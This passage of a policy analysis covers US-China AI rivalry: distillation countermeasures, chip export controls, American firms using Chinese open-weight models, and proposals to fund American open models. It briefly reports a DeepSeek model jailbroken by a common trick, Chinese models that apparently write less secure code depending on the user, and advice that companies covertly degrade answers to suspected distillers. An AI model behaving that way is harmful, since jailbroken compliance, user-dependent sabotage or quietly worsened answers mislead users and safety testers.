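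The agencies' advice could also spoil outsiders' safety tests. They recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. Chinese safety researchers, such as the Fudan team that tested GPT-5.2, send models large numbers of unusual questions, which can look like distillation. If OpenAI quietly gave such a team worse answers, the team might unknowingly publish misleading results. OpenAI could prevent this by registering known safety testers, though it would have to trust them not to pass the answers on.

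Bessent said in July that the government could sanction companies it found guilty of stealing American technology through distillation. It had not done so by 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. Sanctions could also obstruct safety warnings. An American engineer may already need a licence to explain a weakness in a safeguard to Z.ai, because the company is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. If the department added the other five companies to the list, engineers might need a licence to warn most of China's leading developers. The department could avoid this by exempting safety warnings from the licence requirement.

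### Chips and the case for a bigger lead

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. President Trump relaxed the policy in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips.

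Smugglers have got around earlier limits. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on US-Chinese competition, reports that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The House select committee on China has also accused Beijing of using sophisticated smuggling networks, according to ChinaTechNews's *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026).

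Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. When Anthropic published its paper in May 2026, Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their best models in Southeast Asian data centres on chips they couldn't legally have imported into China. Export controls didn't prevent this because they covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, but it still needed the Senate's approval.

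Limiting sales alone leaves this route open. To close it, the United States would need data-centre owners in countries such as Malaysia to identify their real customers, including those renting through front companies. The Biden administration had planned to direct most foreign purchases through a few American cloud companies, which could have done some of this checking, but Trump rescinded those rules. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* (Alper and Nellis, 2026) reports that his officials were drafting new rules for chip sales to allies in March 2026.

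Anthropic wants the government to stop smuggling, remote access and distillation. It thinks this could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, up from several months when it wrote. Anthropic competes with the companies that would fall behind, but it also argues on safety grounds that a close race pressures companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing.

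*Racing to the Precipice* describes roughly this situation, in which a leader with a bigger lead can take more precautions. Anthropic's recent six-week delay equals up to a third of the present lead in cyber ability, but it would be only 6 to 12 percent of a 12- to 24-month lead. A long lead doesn't guarantee that companies will use the time for safety, though, since they also compete with each other.

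Anthropic also argues that the United States has the best prospects for safety talks with China when it has a large lead, because the lead gives it leverage. This is harder to accept, because the most obvious thing Washington could offer Beijing is chips, and selling them would reduce the lead that is supposed to provide the leverage.

The Cold War partly supports both sides. In 1963, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union agreed to a hotline and a ban on most nuclear tests. It agreed to limits on its missiles only in 1972, when it had roughly caught up. China might similarly accept an incident channel while it is well behind, but it would have little reason to accept a speed limit that kept it behind.

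American pressure hasn't stopped China from making agreements so far, though opponents of the controls argue that it removes China's reason to cooperate. Beijing accepted the incident channel less than three weeks after the distillation accusation, and Xi met Trump three days after the new chip limits. China would want to know about a runaway American agent however angry it was about chips. Pressure probably does more damage to proposals that require a sacrifice from China, such as withholding a dangerous model. If Chinese officials expect Washington to restrict their companies anyway, they have less to gain by agreeing.

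The controls may also speed up the growth of China's chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, and that this spending hasn't brought China close to the United States. Anthropic cites an analysis predicting that Huawei's chips would provide only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. But that percentage can fall even while Huawei's output grows rapidly. If Nvidia's output tripled and Huawei's rose by half, it would fall from 4 to 2 percent.

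Beijing's earlier spending shows that it already wanted its own chips, but the export controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and subsidies couldn't easily have provided those customers. The controls probably slow Chinese AI now but make it less dependent on American hardware later. That could make a safety agreement harder to verify, because American officials would know less about how many chips China had and where they were.

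### American businesses that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, hours after Trump returned from Shenzhen, two Republican House committee chairmen published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They were Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China. The select committee's announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

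The chairmen investigated three companies. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on American servers, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The developer of the coding tool Cursor built one of its models on a version of Kimi, and DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. Airbnb told Reuters that it mostly uses American models and keeps its data separate and protected. AsiaOne reports that the US government has also used a Chinese model, on a website that lets people search proposed federal regulations.

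The chairmen compare these models to Huawei's telephone equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations. They include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, systematic testing of the models, and an "AI bill of materials", which is an inventory of the models and other components inside a product.

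The Trump administration has considered wider restrictions. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials discussed several in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could add Chinese laboratories to the Entity List.
- The White House could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
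- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains to target Chinese open models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of these ideas, but Kimi K3's release in July 2026 revived the discussion. The administration was still considering a ban in late August, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026).

A ban on Chinese models would be hard to enforce because, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out, people can download the weights. Engadget's *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* notes that a ban might also violate the constitutional protection of free speech. The Entity List would not necessarily keep Chinese models out either. A source told Axios that listing a laboratory would effectively cut off American access without a licence, but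 Z.ai is already on the list and anyone can still download its models. The list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, so it affects downloads much less than business relationships.

By November, officials were discussing a milder plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Sources told Reuters that the plan was a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The Chinese embassy still objected to politicizing technology.

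### Three risks and what each remedy would do

The proposals address at least three different risks: flaws in the models, dependence on China, and misuse by criminals.

Some Chinese models have serious security flaws. Anthropic's paper cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model from 2025 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8 percent for American models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* adds that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is. Running Qwen on American servers lets Airbnb keep its customers' data away from Beijing, but it doesn't fix flaws in the weights. Flaws also vary from model to model, and CAISI failed to hijack GLM-5.2, so a model's nationality is only a rough guide to its security.

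Dependence on an open-weight model is less severe than dependence on an equipment supplier or a closed service. If Beijing banned exports of Qwen, Airbnb could keep running the copy it has, but it would get no new versions and its copy would slowly become outdated. The chairmen point to signs that the terms are already getting worse, since some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also argue that a model is harder to trace than a telephone mast, but they estimate that replacing a model takes months, while removing Huawei's equipment took years.

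Criminals' use of Chinese models has almost nothing to do with whether American companies such as Airbnb use them. The person who broke into South Korean banks with a DeepSeek model could have done so even if no American company had adopted it.

| Measure | Security flaws | Dependence on China | Misuse by criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use | Removes flawed Chinese models, but sound ones too | Ends it, at the cost of switching | Almost no effect |
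| Hosting only with guarantees and liability | Encourages testing, but may drive out most hosts | Reduces it if hosts withdraw | Slight, since criminals could rent elsewhere |
| Public disclosure | Warns customers but repairs nothing | Discourages some use | No effect |
| Bar on federal work and critical infrastructure | Protects the most sensitive systems | Limits it where it matters most | No direct effect |
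| Bill of materials | Helps companies find a flawed model quickly | Shows where it exists | No effect |
| Warnings and stronger defences | Helps if they cover the models' flaws | No effect | The most useful measure here |

The hosting rule could be nearly as strict as a ban. Since nobody can yet rule out hidden behaviour in a model's weights, a cautious cloud company might refuse to host any Chinese model. A rule requiring a fixed set of tests would be easier to meet.

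A disclosure duty would give the government a record of where Chinese models have spread, which it now lacks. But public disclosure would also show attackers which companies run Qwen, and a duty meant to "name and shame" gives companies a reason to hide a model's origin. Some companies may not know the origin if they bought a product that someone else built on a Chinese model. A confidential bill of materials would avoid much of these problems. If CAISI found a flaw in one version of a model, it could warn the companies that used that version.

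Neither a ban nor a disclosure duty would stop an attacker who has a private copy of a model. Defending against that attacker depends on fixing software, warnings between companies, and the incident channel with China. The chairmen do recommend sharing threat information and strengthening defences. If an attacker used a DeepSeek model against American banks, Chinese engineers who knew the model well might help explain what it had done. But DeepSeek would have less reason to help a government trying to drive it out of the American market.

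There is little evidence yet that a ban would make China less willing to talk. The Chinese experts quoted in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, mostly argue that a ban would expose American weaknesses without stopping Chinese progress. A narrow rule for sensitive systems would probably do the least harm to the talks. China restricts foreign technology in its own government, so it would find such a rule easier to understand than a ban that extended to customer-service software.

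### The case for American open models

Companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, good and easy to customize. If an American model offered the same, many would switch without a law requiring it. The chairmen asked Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

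Hedlin proposes three ways to pay for such models. He wants the government to spend tens of billions of dollars through an advance market commitment, which is a promise to pay for a product if someone makes it. For example, the government could offer $2 billion for an American open-weight model that programs as well as GLM-5.3 and keeps its safeguards through a fixed amount of hostile fine-tuning. A developer could use the offer to attract investors, and the government would pay nothing if nobody succeeded.

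He also wants federal agencies to prefer secure American open models over closed ones where the agencies benefit most from running a model themselves. He suggests that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic consider selling American open-weight developers the right to distil their models, which would turn an improper practice into a legal business. However, the buyers would publish the resulting weights, so Chinese developers could get some of the same ability for free. The closed companies might therefore refuse to sell or charge a very high price.

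The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, would offer them something other than money. American antitrust law limits how far competitors can cooperate, and leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them work together against security threats. The institute's authors, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, propose giving it to them in exchange for open-weight models. It would work like this:

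1. Congress protects participating companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate on safety or against theft and distillation.
2. A company that wants this protection commits to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule.
3. Independent evaluators test the risks of each version before release.
4. If it passes, the company publishes the weights. Any cloud company can then offer the model, and competition among them pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

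The plan's schedule is important because American companies publish open-weight models only now and then, and a business can't plan around a release that may never have a successor. With a schedule, Airbnb would know when to expect the next version.

Companies might not accept the trade. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share information about distillation, and the competition authorities are fairly tolerant of exchanges about cyber threats, so a company might decide that a little more legal certainty is not worth giving away a model. The offer would be more attractive if it covered cooperation that is legally riskier, such as an agreement to slow down.

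Timing is another difficulty, because companies would prefer to publish old models that no longer earn much. If the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured in cyber ability is similar in other fields, an American model published 12 months after its closed version would be five to eight months behind its Chinese competitors. To keep up, American companies would have to publish their models while they were still valuable. An older model might be good enough for customer service, where price matters more, but probably not for programming.

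The risk tests create a further problem, because an American model that could compete with GLM-5.3 at programming would also be good at cyberattacks, and a strict evaluator would block it. Congress would then have to decide whether the company kept its antitrust protection. If it did, companies could promise models that they expected to fail the tests. If it didn't, evaluators would be under pressure to approve a dangerous model so that the company could deliver what it had promised.

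American open models would reduce dependence more than the other two risks. They would help with security flaws only if they were better tested than the Chinese models they replaced. They could increase misuse because they would add to the models criminals can download, and even a safe new model would leave dangerous older ones available.

Hedlin's answer to misuse depends on the research that would accompany American models. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to develop ways of removing dangerous abilities and adding safeguards that users can't easily strip out. It could then share these methods with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. A method for removing knowledge of pathogens would be well suited to sharing, because American researchers could publish it with a model that used it, and Chinese engineers could download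 the model and check that the method worked.
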